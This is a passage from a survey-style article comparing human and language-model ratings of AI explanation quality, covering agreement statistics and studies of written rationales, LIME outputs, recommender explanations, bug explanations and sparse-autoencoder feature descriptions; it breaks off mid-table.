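# Where human raters and language-model raters disagree about explanation quality

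## What explanation ratings measure and how agreement is computed

Explanations of AI systems are accounts, meant for people, of why a system gave a certain output or what some part inside it does. For a long time, people judged how good these explanations were. A crowdworker might rate them on a five-star scale, or a researcher might read through examples. Then there were too many explanations for people to read. In the project behind OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller language model. Later tools produce millions of explanations. Language models now do much of the grading, and people who rely on the grades need to know how closely they match human grades and whether human grades are a sound standard.

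### Three kinds of explanation

The most familiar kind of explanation is a written reason for an answer or a recommendation. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) contains human ratings of 3,500 such reasons for answers to commonsense questions. One question is whether a man got mosquito bites from falling asleep on his couch or from camping in the woods. A crowdworker's explanation that couches are indoors, where mosquitoes are rare, and that wooded areas are full of them got five stars out of five. Another question is whether a woman woke up because she took sleeping pills or because her husband was snoring. GPT-3.5 argued for the pills, saying that they are a direct cause of awakening and snoring only an indirect one. That explanation got one star, although the raters also marked it as well written, relevant and clear about the difference between the two answers.

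Explanation methods such as LIME produce numbers, whereas a person would write sentences. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain a single prediction of any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input (a text with some words missing, for instance), runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the classifier, L measures how poorly g approximates f in the neighbourhood of the input defined by π, and Ω penalises the complexity of g. When g is linear, its weights are the explanation.

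In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed raters LIME output for an iris flower that could be either virginica or versicolor. The weights were 0.19 for petal length, 0.03 for sepal width, 0.02 for sepal length and −0.01 for petal width, with positive weights favouring virginica and negative ones versicolor. So the classifier leaned towards virginica, almost entirely because of the long petals.

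The third kind of explanation describes a network's internal parts. A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that responds to some pattern in the input. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to split another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature that responds to phrases like "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Its description begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and then mentions returns and reversals. Researchers use similar descriptions for the components of a circuit, a group of network parts that carry out some computation together.

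The explainer is the person or system that produced the explanation. In these examples, the explainers were a crowdworker, GPT-3.5, LIME, and a language model that had read passages on which the feature was active.

### Giving an opinion and making a prediction

A rater can read an explanation and say how good it is, or use it for a task whose result someone else can check. A model judge is a language model that gives its opinion of an explanation as a rating, a pass or fail, or a choice between two explanations. A scorer is a language model that uses an explanation to predict what a network component does and is graded on its predictions.

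Wang and colleagues asked 38 people, GPT-4o and Mistral-7.2B to name a flower's species from the explanation alone and then rate statements such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process." They collected 38 responses from each model. GPT-4o's ratings did not reflect how much the explanations helped it name the species. It gave very different ratings to LIME, to a method that shows similar flowers, and to no explanation, but its accuracy did not differ significantly between the three. The prompt also listed the flower's measurements and the averages for each species, so GPT-4o may not have needed an explanation.

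Researchers in the field use terms loosely. *C²R* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders, uses both "Predictor" and "Judge" for a scorer, a model that guesses whether a feature will respond to a new text.

Four scoring tasks for features recur in the literature. The oldest is simulation, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in the technical paper with the same title as OpenAI's announcement. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, an explainer model sees text and a neuron's activation, or how strongly it responds, at each token (a word or piece of a word), then writes a short description. A second model uses the description to predict the activation at each token of an evaluation text. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but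 the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

Detection is a less demanding task, in which the scorer reads a whole passage and says whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Paulo and colleagues reasoned that whether an SAE feature responds at all is the most important thing to predict, because the feature is inactive on nearly all text. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

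A 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, a research group, uses the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "responds to the word stop" is too broad because it covers every real case (high recall) but also many false ones (low precision). "Responds to stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, since it misses the cases after "won't". Fuzzing tends to score the broad description well because "stop" is the right token. Detection can expose the problem, but only if the test includes passages where "stop" doesn't follow "don't" or "won't", and a random sample will seldom include them.

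Intruder detection scores a feature without using an explanation. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) asked a person or a model to pick the odd one out of five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that does not. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. A high score means that the feature has a pattern a reader can pick up. The score rates only the feature, so someone could still describe a high-scoring feature badly. Researchers use a cut-off to decide which scores count as interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structure, sets it at 50% accuracy. The released code also flags features whose accuracy is better than chance at the 5% significance level, a looser test that 61 of the 141 features pass.

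### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the explained system does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged NLP researchers, who often conflated the two, to distinguish them.

An explanation can sound plausible without accurately describing the model, or the reverse. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME then showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" is an absurd reason to call a text atheist, but it was informative about the classifier, because the word occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

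Movie recommendations provide the reverse case. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) gave a language model varying amounts of information for writing explanations, and 216 people rated a selection of them. The model wrote the highest-rated set, which averaged 3.63 out of 5, without being told what the viewer had watched or how the recommender had chosen the film. It tended to invent a viewing history or a favourite genre instead.

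Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion can measure only how plausible an explanation is, because people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation against it would not need the explanation. The argument applies equally to a model judge that sees only the text. Their paper also warns against treating an explanation's usefulness as proof that it is faithful to the model. It describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system, even though every explanation would be false.

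*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a check of faithfulness must be able to refute the explanation. The scoring tasks that use a description can do this to some extent, because the predictions can fail if the description is wrong about when the feature responds. But these tasks test a correlation, and OpenAI cautioned that a high-scoring description could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

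Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and in practice it may well increase with plausibility. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between GPT-4o's plausibility ratings and a separate measure of causal faithfulness, but urges caution because the sample is small. Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that technical language in a medical explanation may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

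### Measuring agreement

Two raters show level agreement when they give the same explanation the same score, and rank agreement when they put explanations in the same order, whatever scores they give. The usual statistics differ mainly in which kind of agreement they measure.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which both raters give the same verdict. It is easy to interpret, but it can be inflated when one verdict is much more common than the other. If people pass 9 explanations out of 10, a judge that passes every explanation without reading it agrees with them 90% of the time.

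Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p for raw agreement and c for the agreement expected by chance, kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the chance level. Suppose that humans pass 5 of 10 explanations, and a judge passes those 5 and 4 of the others:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Humans fail | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 10 |

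The two raters agree on 6 of the 10 items, so raw agreement is 60%. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. It is 0.5 × 0.9 for a shared pass plus 0.5 × 0.1 for a shared fail, or 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The judge caught one of the five bad explanations. All its errors were on the lenient side, which can be seen in the table but not from kappa.

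Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − D/E, where D is the disagreement observed between raters of the same item and E is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were pooled and paired at random. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which 4 and 5 disagree less than 1 and 5. Wardatzky and colleagues cite 0.67 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. For the ten explanations above, alpha is about 0.10, lower than kappa, because pooling the ratings makes the judge's higher pass rate count as disagreement.

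Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order matters. Kendall's tau also uses ranks, and compares the number of pairs that two raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. The intraclass correlation divides the variance between items by the total variance, which includes differences between raters and leftover noise. A "consistency" version leaves out the differences between raters, so a judge who scores every item higher by the same amount doesn't lower the result.

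Suppose humans rate three explanations 1, 2 and 3 on a five-point scale, and a language-model judge rates the same three 3, 4 and 5.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often do the raters give identical scores? | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does identical scoring exceed chance? | −0.125 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | How much smaller than chance is the disagreement? | 0 |
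| Pearson correlation | Do the scores rise and fall together in a straight line? | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | Do the raters put the items in the same order? | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation | How much of the variance comes from the items? | 0.33 (consistency version: 1) |

A user can rely fully on this judge to pick the best of the three explanations, but not to certify from its score that an explanation meets a standard. With a pass mark of 3, humans pass one explanation and the judge passes all three. Paulo and Belrose found a milder mismatch in real data, in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 3.5's intruder-detection scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with human scores over 56 features, but the model mostly scored the features lower than people did.

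### The human baseline

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another on the same items. This human baseline varies a great deal. Brassard and colleagues' raters reached an alpha of 0.87 on which answer an explanation supports and 0.37 on whether it is well written. When GPT-4o replaced one random rater, the alphas were 0.86 and 0.41. An alpha of 0.4 is therefore about as high as people reach on writing quality, but less than half of what they reach on which answer is supported. In the movie study, viewers barely agreed with one another, with alphas between 0.04 and 0.11 depending on the set of explanations, so a model could hardly agree with each of them.

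A respectable correlation between a model and a human rater can also look worse when compared with the correlation between two humans. On 40 features, Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.87 between two people's intruder-detection scores. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's but only 0.69 with the other's. These figures are rough because each feature had only three to five trials.

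Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, add that agreement with people supports a model judge only if the human ratings measure the right thing. Vague instructions can leave raters answering different questions, and human panels may disagree for reasons that an average hides. The paper also cites evidence that noisy human labels can make a judge's correlation with people look artificially high. Sometimes the judge and the people do different tasks. For SummEval, a set of rated summaries, people compared five summaries at a time on a five-point scale, while later studies had models score them one at a time on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100.

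The human baseline also has to be calculated the same way as the model's agreement score. An average of many people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, so a model judge will usually correlate better with the average than one person does with another. Comparing those two correlations overstates how well the judge performs relative to people. A fairer test removes one person from the panel and compares both that person's ratings and the judge's with the average of the remaining raters.

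## Studies in which people and models rate the same written explanations

### Two studies from 2024

ACORN has far more human ratings than any other study in this section. Brassard and colleagues gave 700 crowdworkers a qualification test, hand-picked 28 of them after trial rounds, and had five people rate each of the 3,500 explanations on eight criteria, for a total of 140,000 ratings. People wrote 2,000 of the explanations and GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000. The other 500 were human explanations that GPT-3.5 had polished for fluency, without any context that might have helped it improve the content. The researchers included the polished set so that good writing would not be a reliable sign of a good explanation.

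The main judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemma 2 27B, all current in mid-2024. Each received a word-for-word copy of the guidelines written for the crowdworkers. To see whether a judge could pass for a member of the panel, Brassard and colleagues checked how Krippendorff's alpha changed when the judge replaced one randomly chosen person. If alpha falls, the judge is further from the other four raters than the person it replaced. They also correlated each judge's ratings with the majority vote of all five people. These are the results for GPT-4o:

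| Criterion | Alpha, five people | Alpha, GPT-4o replacing one | Spearman correlation of GPT-4o with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer it supports | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5 stars) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Well written | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Related to the question | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Factual | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| New information | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
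| Unnecessary information | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Contrasts the answers | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The paper's two versions give different accounts of what happens when a model replaces a human rater. In the abstract of the first, from May 2024, Brassard and colleagues reported that this "more often lowered" agreement. According to the final abstract, larger models maintained or increased it. The two abstracts cover different models. The first version tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the appendix of the final version still lists all four. GPT-3.5 and Gemini each lower the average alpha from 0.57 to 0.55 and PaLM 2 lowers it to 0.54, while GPT-4 raises it to 0.58. Both abstracts are accurate for the models they cover, and the final version is the one to cite because it includes both sets.

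These shifts look tiny partly because the judge belongs to only four of the ten pairs that five raters form. If the other six pairs agree as well as before, an average of 0.59 implies that GPT-4o agrees with individual people at roughly 0.61, while people agree with one another at 0.57. The same calculation gives roughly 0.52 for GPT-3.5. A model can agree with people better than they agree among themselves if it tends to give the typical rating, since each person sometimes departs from it.

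GPT-4o follows the human majority much less closely on unnecessary information than on the other criteria. Noisy human ratings can't explain this, because people agree slightly more about unnecessary information than about good writing. The other judges also did poorly on it, with correlations from 0.19 for Gemma 2 27B to 0.54 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Brassard and colleagues then tested whether adding a model improves a small panel. The majority vote of four people correlated at 0.91 with the vote of all five, and adding a model's vote raised the correlation by only 0.004. With three people, adding a model slightly lowered it. With two people, adding a model raised it by 0.019, to 0.83, while adding a third person raised it to 0.89. This comparison favours people, though, because the third person's vote is also part of the five-person standard. An independent panel would have been a fairer standard.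 They recommend using models for development and filtering, and people for the final stage.

In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) sampled 300 explanations from three datasets and collected 900 human annotations of how informative and clear the explanations were. They compared these annotations with ChatGPT's ratings on scales of two, three and seven points. ChatGPT's ratings matched people's better on the coarser scales.

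Some of that improvement comes simply from having fewer ratings to choose from. Suppose a person gives an explanation 5 out of 7 and the judge gives it 7. They disagree, but if they could only choose good or bad, both would probably choose good. Random guesses would also match half the time on a two-point scale, compared with one time in seven on a seven-point scale. A high agreement figure on a two-point scale is therefore weaker evidence than the same figure on a seven-point scale. A coarse scale can still be the right choice for someone who only needs a pass or a fail, but it can't rank the explanations that pass.

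Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's judgments also came closer to people's when it compared two explanations, or when the prompt included examples similar in meaning to the item being rated. They checked the comparisons against 8,346 human annotations.

### Thirty-eight people and one model sampled 38 times

A language model's ratings can seem to separate good explanations from bad ones much better than people's ratings do because the model gives similar answers each time. The iris study by Wang and colleagues is a clear example. Its 38 participants were mostly researchers and students, with an average age of 29. For each of six flowers, they rated five statements under three conditions: LIME weights, similar flowers and no explanation. The 38 responses from each model were repeated samples at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds some randomness to its output.

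Wang and colleagues used an analysis of variance to test whether each kind of judge rated the three conditions differently. The F value is the ratio of the variation between conditions to the variation within them, and a large F means the differences between the averages are unlikely to be noise.

| Statement about | GPT-4o | Mistral-7.2B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 5,385 | 56.48 | 22.86 |
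| Satisfaction | 6,071 | 84.50 | 28.91 |
| Completeness | 5,036 | 133.91 | 26.57 |
| Usefulness | 5,790 | 148.54 | 29.15 |
| Trustworthiness | 5,636 | 147.45 | 21.67 |

People, GPT-4o and Mistral all rated the two real explanations differently from no explanation. GPT-4o also rated LIME differently from the similar flowers on all five statements, and Mistral did so on four, but people did not do so on any.

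GPT-4o's larger F statistic doesn't show that it is over 200 times as sensitive as people, because F also depends on the spread and number of ratings. For groups of equal size, F = nV/W, where n is the number of ratings per condition, V is the variance of the condition averages and W is the average variance within a condition. If three conditions average 4.0, 3.8 and 2.0, with 38 ratings each, F is about 46 when individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. With the same averages and a standard deviation of 0.1, F is about 4,600. F also grows in proportion to n, so a researcher could easily multiply it by ten by sampling the model 380 times per condition.

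Thirty-eight responses from GPT-4o to the same prompt come from one trained network and differ only through random sampling, whereas 38 people differ in their backgrounds, tastes and readings of the word "trust". *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on language models in psychology, warns that treating such responses as independent participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this practice pseudoreplication and compares it to counting one participant who reads 40 sentences as 40 participants.

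Under a standard formula, m responses from one judge count as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent judges, where r is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between judges. With m = 38 and r = 0.9, that is about 1.1 independent judges. The 0.9 is only illustrative, because the iris study has too few models to estimate r.

The F test supports the conclusion that GPT-4o would probably show the same preference between the two methods again, given this prompt and these six flowers. It doesn't support a conclusion about model judges in general, which would require testing more models. A general conclusion about LIME would require many more cases than six flowers.

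The test may also have missed a preference among the human raters. Its degrees of freedom (2 and 111) show that it treated each person's ratings of the three conditions as if they came from three different people. Comparing each person's ratings of LIME with the same person's ratings of the similar flowers would have been more sensitive.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of LIME did not differ significantly from people's on any statement. Its ratings differed on four statements for the similar flowers and on all five when there was no explanation. The gaps between judges were largest when there was no explanation, which is also when a statement like "I understand this explanation" makes the least sense. Mistral's ratings differed from people's on four statements for LIME and on none for the similar flowers. The two models therefore disagreed with people about different explanations,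 and a study that used only one of them would have been misleading about the other.

### Movie explanations rated by 216 people and 14 models

Wardatzky and colleagues used more than two judges, and their study has more criteria and far more explanations than the iris study. It starts with a recommender that finds a path through a graph of films and their features. One path runs from *Interstellar*, which a viewer had watched, through the genre "drama film" to the recommended film, *Dark Water*. An explanation based on this path reflects how the recommender actually chose the film.

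For 989 recommendations, gpt-oss 120b wrote explanations under 18 prompts. The prompts differed in whether they described the reader, listed films the viewer had watched, described the recommender and its path, or set the goal of making the system transparent. The judges were:

- five large open-weight models: Mistral Large 3, Cogito 2.1, DeepSeek V3.1, MiniMax M2.5 and gpt-oss 120b itself;
- six small ones: Nemotron 3 Nano, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4, GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B;
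- three proprietary ones: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast.

Each judge was asked to imagine looking for a film on a Friday evening, saw three films from the viewer's history, and then rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on six criteria. These were satisfaction, transparency, understanding why the film was recommended, persuasiveness, the quality of the recommendation, and scrutability, which is whether the explanation would help the reader notice a wrong recommendation. Including repeated runs, the judges produced almost nine million usable ratings.

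People could not rate that many. Wardatzky and colleagues picked five of the 18 prompts and 20 explanations from each, and recruited participants online. After failed attention checks removed 18 of them, 216 remained. Each person rated eight explanations, all written under the same prompt, so each explanation got about 17 human raters. Averaged over the six criteria, the results were:

| What the prompt contained | Human mean | Model mean | Human minus model | Human rank | Model rank |
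|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, transparency goal | 3.629 | 3.548 | 0.080 | 1 | 2 |
| Lay reader, viewing history, transparency goal | 3.573 | 3.539 | 0.033 | 2 | 3 |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.495 | 3.474 | 0.021 | 3 | 4 |
| Viewing history | 3.494 | 3.584 | −0.090 | 4 | 1 |
| Baseline: the recommender's path only | 3.118 | 2.608 | 0.510 | 5 | 5 |

People's and models' ratings are within a tenth of a point of each other on four of the five rows, but models' ratings are half a point lower on the baseline. The baseline explanations were the shortest of the 18 sets, at about 28 words in a single sentence, while the longest set averaged about 150 words.

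People and models both gave the one-sentence baseline explanations the lowest average rating, but they ranked the other four differently. Those four averages are so close together in both columns that their order may not mean much. The correlation between the two columns of means is 0.96, almost entirely because of the baseline. Without that row it drops to 0.19, and the rank correlation with all five rows is only 0.4.

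#### An explanation that could not be true

Human raters preferred the explanations for which gpt-oss had to invent both the viewer's tastes and the recommender's reasoning. Wardatzky and colleagues point out that these explanations therefore could not be factually correct. Models ranked them second and preferred explanations that used real films from the viewer's history, although gpt-oss still had no information about how the recommender had chosen the film.

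The baseline was the only one of the five with access to the recommender's path, yet both people and models ranked it last. Judging the models by their agreement with people would count this shared mistake as a success.

Either group would have struggled to do better. Raters saw only some of the viewer's films, so they could not rule out that an invented film was on the full list. They also could not see the path. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest that people might spot false statements more easily in explanations of recommendations made to them, and they advise checking the facts separately.

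#### Disagreement among people and among models

Participants agreed little in their ratings (the alphas given earlier were 0.04 to 0.11) and not much more on how to order the explanations. The average Kendall's tau between two participants ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 depending on the prompt, and some pairs put the explanations in nearly opposite orders.

Wardatzky and colleagues deliberately included explanations on which the models' ratings varied little, moderately and a lot. People disagreed about all of them, which suggests that their disagreement was not due to a sample of unusually ambiguous explanations. For baseline explanations on which the models agreed most, the standard deviation of ratings was 0.55 among models and 1.26 among people. For those on which the models agreed least, it was 0.80 among models and 1.28 among people. Agreement among models therefore does not indicate that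 people would agree.

The models agreed with one another mainly on rank order. The average tau between two models was 0.66, but alpha between the models stayed below 0.67 for every prompt and criterion. Alpha was highest for the quality of the recommendation, at only 0.19 to 0.30. Gemma 3 27B gave the highest ratings overall, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the lowest.

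Some models also gave inconsistent ratings. At a temperature of 0.3, Gemma, Mistral and Phi-4 gave identical ratings across repeated runs more than 70% of the time, while MiniMax did so 16% of the time.

Larger models' ratings tended to be closer to people's. The closest were Grok 4.1 Fast's, with an alpha of 0.45 and a tau of 0.41. The comparison probably used averaged human ratings, so although Grok's alpha is several times higher than the agreement between people, it doesn't show that Grok is a better rater than a typical participant. All 14 models are well behind the best available at the end of 2026, and the three proprietary ones were cheaper versions even when the study was run.

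#### Scrutability

People and models disagreed most about scrutability. People rated it highest of all the criteria, at 3.78. The models' average was below 3, although that figure covers all 18 prompts and so isn't strictly comparable. The models also disagreed with one another, with alphas of zero or lower.

People who liked an explanation in other respects generally also said it would help them notice a bad recommendation, a quality called scrutability. The models' scrutability ratings were much less closely tied to their other ratings. The correlation between scrutability and recommendation quality was 0.61 higher for people than for models, and scrutability's correlations with persuasiveness and understanding were 0.55 and 0.50 higher.

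Wardatzky and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because participants were rating recommendations meant for somebody else. But they note that this should also have affected ratings of the recommendation's quality, and it didn't. Another possibility is a halo effect, in which people form a general impression and then give similar answers to every question. If so, the models' ratings may have followed the literal wording of the question more closely than people's did, since an invented account of why a film was chosen would be little help in catching errors. But the models disagreed with one another, so it is hard to conclude that they were right as a group.

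The models showed some halo effects. The film and the viewer's history were the same for every prompt, so ratings of the recommendation's quality should have been too. But DeepSeek V3.1's average rating for this criterion ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 depending on the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5's average varied least, but still ranged from 1.74 to 2.55.

#### Length and difficulty

People and models both gave higher ratings to longer explanations. The Spearman correlation between rating and word count was 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. Both also gave higher ratings to text that was harder to read. The correlation between rating and Flesch Reading Ease, a score that is higher for text with shorter words and sentences, was −0.31 for people and −0.53 for models.

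These correlations don't show that length or difficulty caused the higher ratings, because longer explanations usually contained more information and the very short ones all came from a single prompt. Separating the effects of length and content would require experiments that change the length while keeping the content fixed. Still, the participants, like models, tended to rate long, dense text higher, so a judge that agreed perfectly with them would do the same.

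A smaller difference appeared when the prompt gave gpt-oss the goal of making the recommender more transparent. Both people and models rated the resulting explanations as more transparent, but only the models also rated them higher for helping the reader understand the recommendation.

### Passing and failing explanations of program failures

The human raters in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) had a standard of correctness, unlike those in the movie study. The researchers took bugs from real Java projects, translated them into Python to make it less likely that models had memorised them, and had gpt-5-mini explain why each program failed its test. Twelve people, mostly graduate students in computer science, judged 24 of these explanations, three for each of eight bugs, alongside a short description of the true cause.

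Each person passed or failed every explanation on four criteria: whether it identified the problem, gave a clear causal chain, suggested concrete next steps, and was brief. The language-model judges were gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, and each judged every explanation 12 times. The figures for the judges are averages of the three.

| Criterion | People pass | Judges pass | Judge and person give the same verdict |
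|---|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Clear causal chain | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Concrete next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Brevity | 58% | 90% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that model judges are a reliable proxy for people on the first three criteria but need calibration on brevity. Grok-4.1-fast rated 99% of the explanations brief enough, while people rated 58% brief enough. People also rated brevity the hardest criterion to apply, and all 12 never gave the same verdict on whether an explanation was brief enough.

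The agreement figures make the case for the other three criteria look much stronger than it is. A judge that passed every explanation without reading it would score 91%, 78% and 90% agreement. On average, the three judges scored slightly lower than that on each criterion. Grok-4.1-fast passed every explanation on concrete next steps, and its 90% agreement on that criterion was the highest of the three judges. Kappa, calculated from the published pass rates, ranges from −0.02 to 0.16 across the three judges and four criteria, where 0 is chance-level agreement.

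The low kappa between people and models may reflect the 24 explanations more than the judges. The published vote splits imply that, for each explanation, at least half of the people gave a pass on each of the first three criteria. No explanation had a cause that a majority thought was wrong, so the study could not test whether a judge would catch one. Kappa among the people may have been just as low. The data do support the conclusion that both groups thought most of these explanations were right, and that the models were more lenient about the clarity of the causal chain.

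DeepSeek-V3.2 was also more consistent than people. It gave the same verdict all 12 times on 92% of the explanations for each of the first three criteria, though the figure for gpt-5-mini was only 38%. People were unanimous on between 17% and 42%. But this compares 12 people with one model asked 12 times, the same mismatch as in the iris study.

Better evidence for the judges comes from another part of the study, in which the explanations varied much more. Porbeck and colleagues gave the models 93 different combinations of code, tests, error messages and other material, scored the resulting explanations out of six, and asked the same model to repair the bug using the explanation. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was given three pieces of material, its repairs passed the failing test 34% of the time with explanations in the lowest-scoring quarter and 89% of the time with those in the highest-scoring quarter.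 With no explanation, the rate was 50%.

So the scores were related to how useful the explanations were. Two of the six points came from automatic checks, but the criteria about causes and next steps correlated most closely with successful repairs. However, the scores may partly have reflected how easy each bug was, since simple bugs are easier to explain and to fix. There were only 12 bugs.

### Agreement by criterion

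*XAI-Arena* (2026), which presents a framework for having models judge the output of explanation methods, reports that earlier studies found moderate to strong correlations between model and human judgments. ACORN's average of 0.72 fits that description. But an average over criteria is of limited use for choosing a judge, because agreement differs greatly and fairly systematically from one criterion to another.

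People and models agree most on criteria that can be judged from the text alone. GPT-4o followed ACORN's raters most closely on which answer an explanation supports and whether it contrasts the alternatives. People and models also agree about large differences in quality, which can likewise be judged without knowledge of the system being explained. Both rated a real explanation of the iris classifier differently from a missing one, and both rated a single sentence about a film lower than a full paragraph.

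Models are more lenient than people about unnecessary text and loose reasoning. The program-failure judges passed far more explanations on brevity than people did, and more on the causal chain. ACORN's results on unnecessary information suggest the same weakness, although a low correlation could mean that the models were either too lenient or inconsistent. The movie models were harsher than people on very short explanations. Together, the results suggest that models penalise missing detail more than people do and excess detail less, but this is still a guess because the studies used different judges and different kinds of explanation. Not all model judges are lenient, since MiniMax and Claude Haiku gave low ratings.

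On many criteria, models and people give nearly the same average ratings, but the models' ratings vary less. The four longer kinds of movie explanation are the clearest example. In such cases a model can estimate the average human rating quite well, but its ratings don't show how much people disagree. That disagreement matters if an explanation has to work for a particular reader, or for nearly all readers. An average of 3.5 could mean that everyone found the explanation tolerable, or that half found it excellent and half found it poor.

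Agreement among several model judges cannot substitute for human ratings. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) studied the explanations that models give of their own answers after quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. On trustworthiness, the ratings of two judges, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of 0.86, while those of a third, Gemma 3 27B, were unrelated to either. On coherence, all three agreed moderately to strongly. But no judge's ratings correlated significantly with those from a user study on either criterion. The highest correlation was 0.50, for GPT-OSS-120B on coherence, with a p-value of 0.10. This combination implies only about 12 data points, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8.

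## Studies in which people check model ratings of features and circuits

Descriptions of features are harder for people to judge than everyday explanations, which they can check against common knowledge. Nobody can tell whether "responds to words for round shapes" is right without seeing when the feature is active. So researchers who check a model's ratings of features seldom ask people only for an opinion. They usually have people do the scorer's prediction task and then compare their answers with the model's.

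### The first checks

In the earliest check, part of their 2023 neuron study, Bills and colleagues showed people the same text and activations they used to test the simulating model, and had them rate and rank five explanations of a neuron. People tended to prefer explanations with higher simulation scores, and did so more consistently as the gap between two scores grew. This is evidence that human ratings and simulation scores put explanations in a similar order, mainly when the explanations differ a lot, but not that they agree on how good each explanation is.

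Paulo and colleagues also compared scores with human evaluations in their 2024 work on detection and fuzzing. Paulo and Belrose later pointed out that the people in that work did not do exactly the same task as the models. Any disagreement could therefore have come from the difference in tasks as well as from the raters.

The scoring tasks have since spread without the human check. SAEBench, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a detection score calculated without human raters. Anyone who reports this score as a measure of how well people can understand a set of features is relying on earlier evidence about other features and older models. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites Paulo and colleagues to support using GPT-5.6 Luna as a scorer, although that model did not exist at the time of the original check. The paper also reports a small check of its own.

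### Newer checks

Other recent papers also include new checks. Paulo and Belrose did intruder detection by hand. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, had people describe features and predict when those features would be active. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, asked researchers to rate accounts of what features do. For circuits, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, collected human ratings of descriptions and plans for testing them.

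| Study | What people did | Judge or scorer | People | Items | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Picked the odd passage out | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | The authors | 56 features | r = 0.84 |
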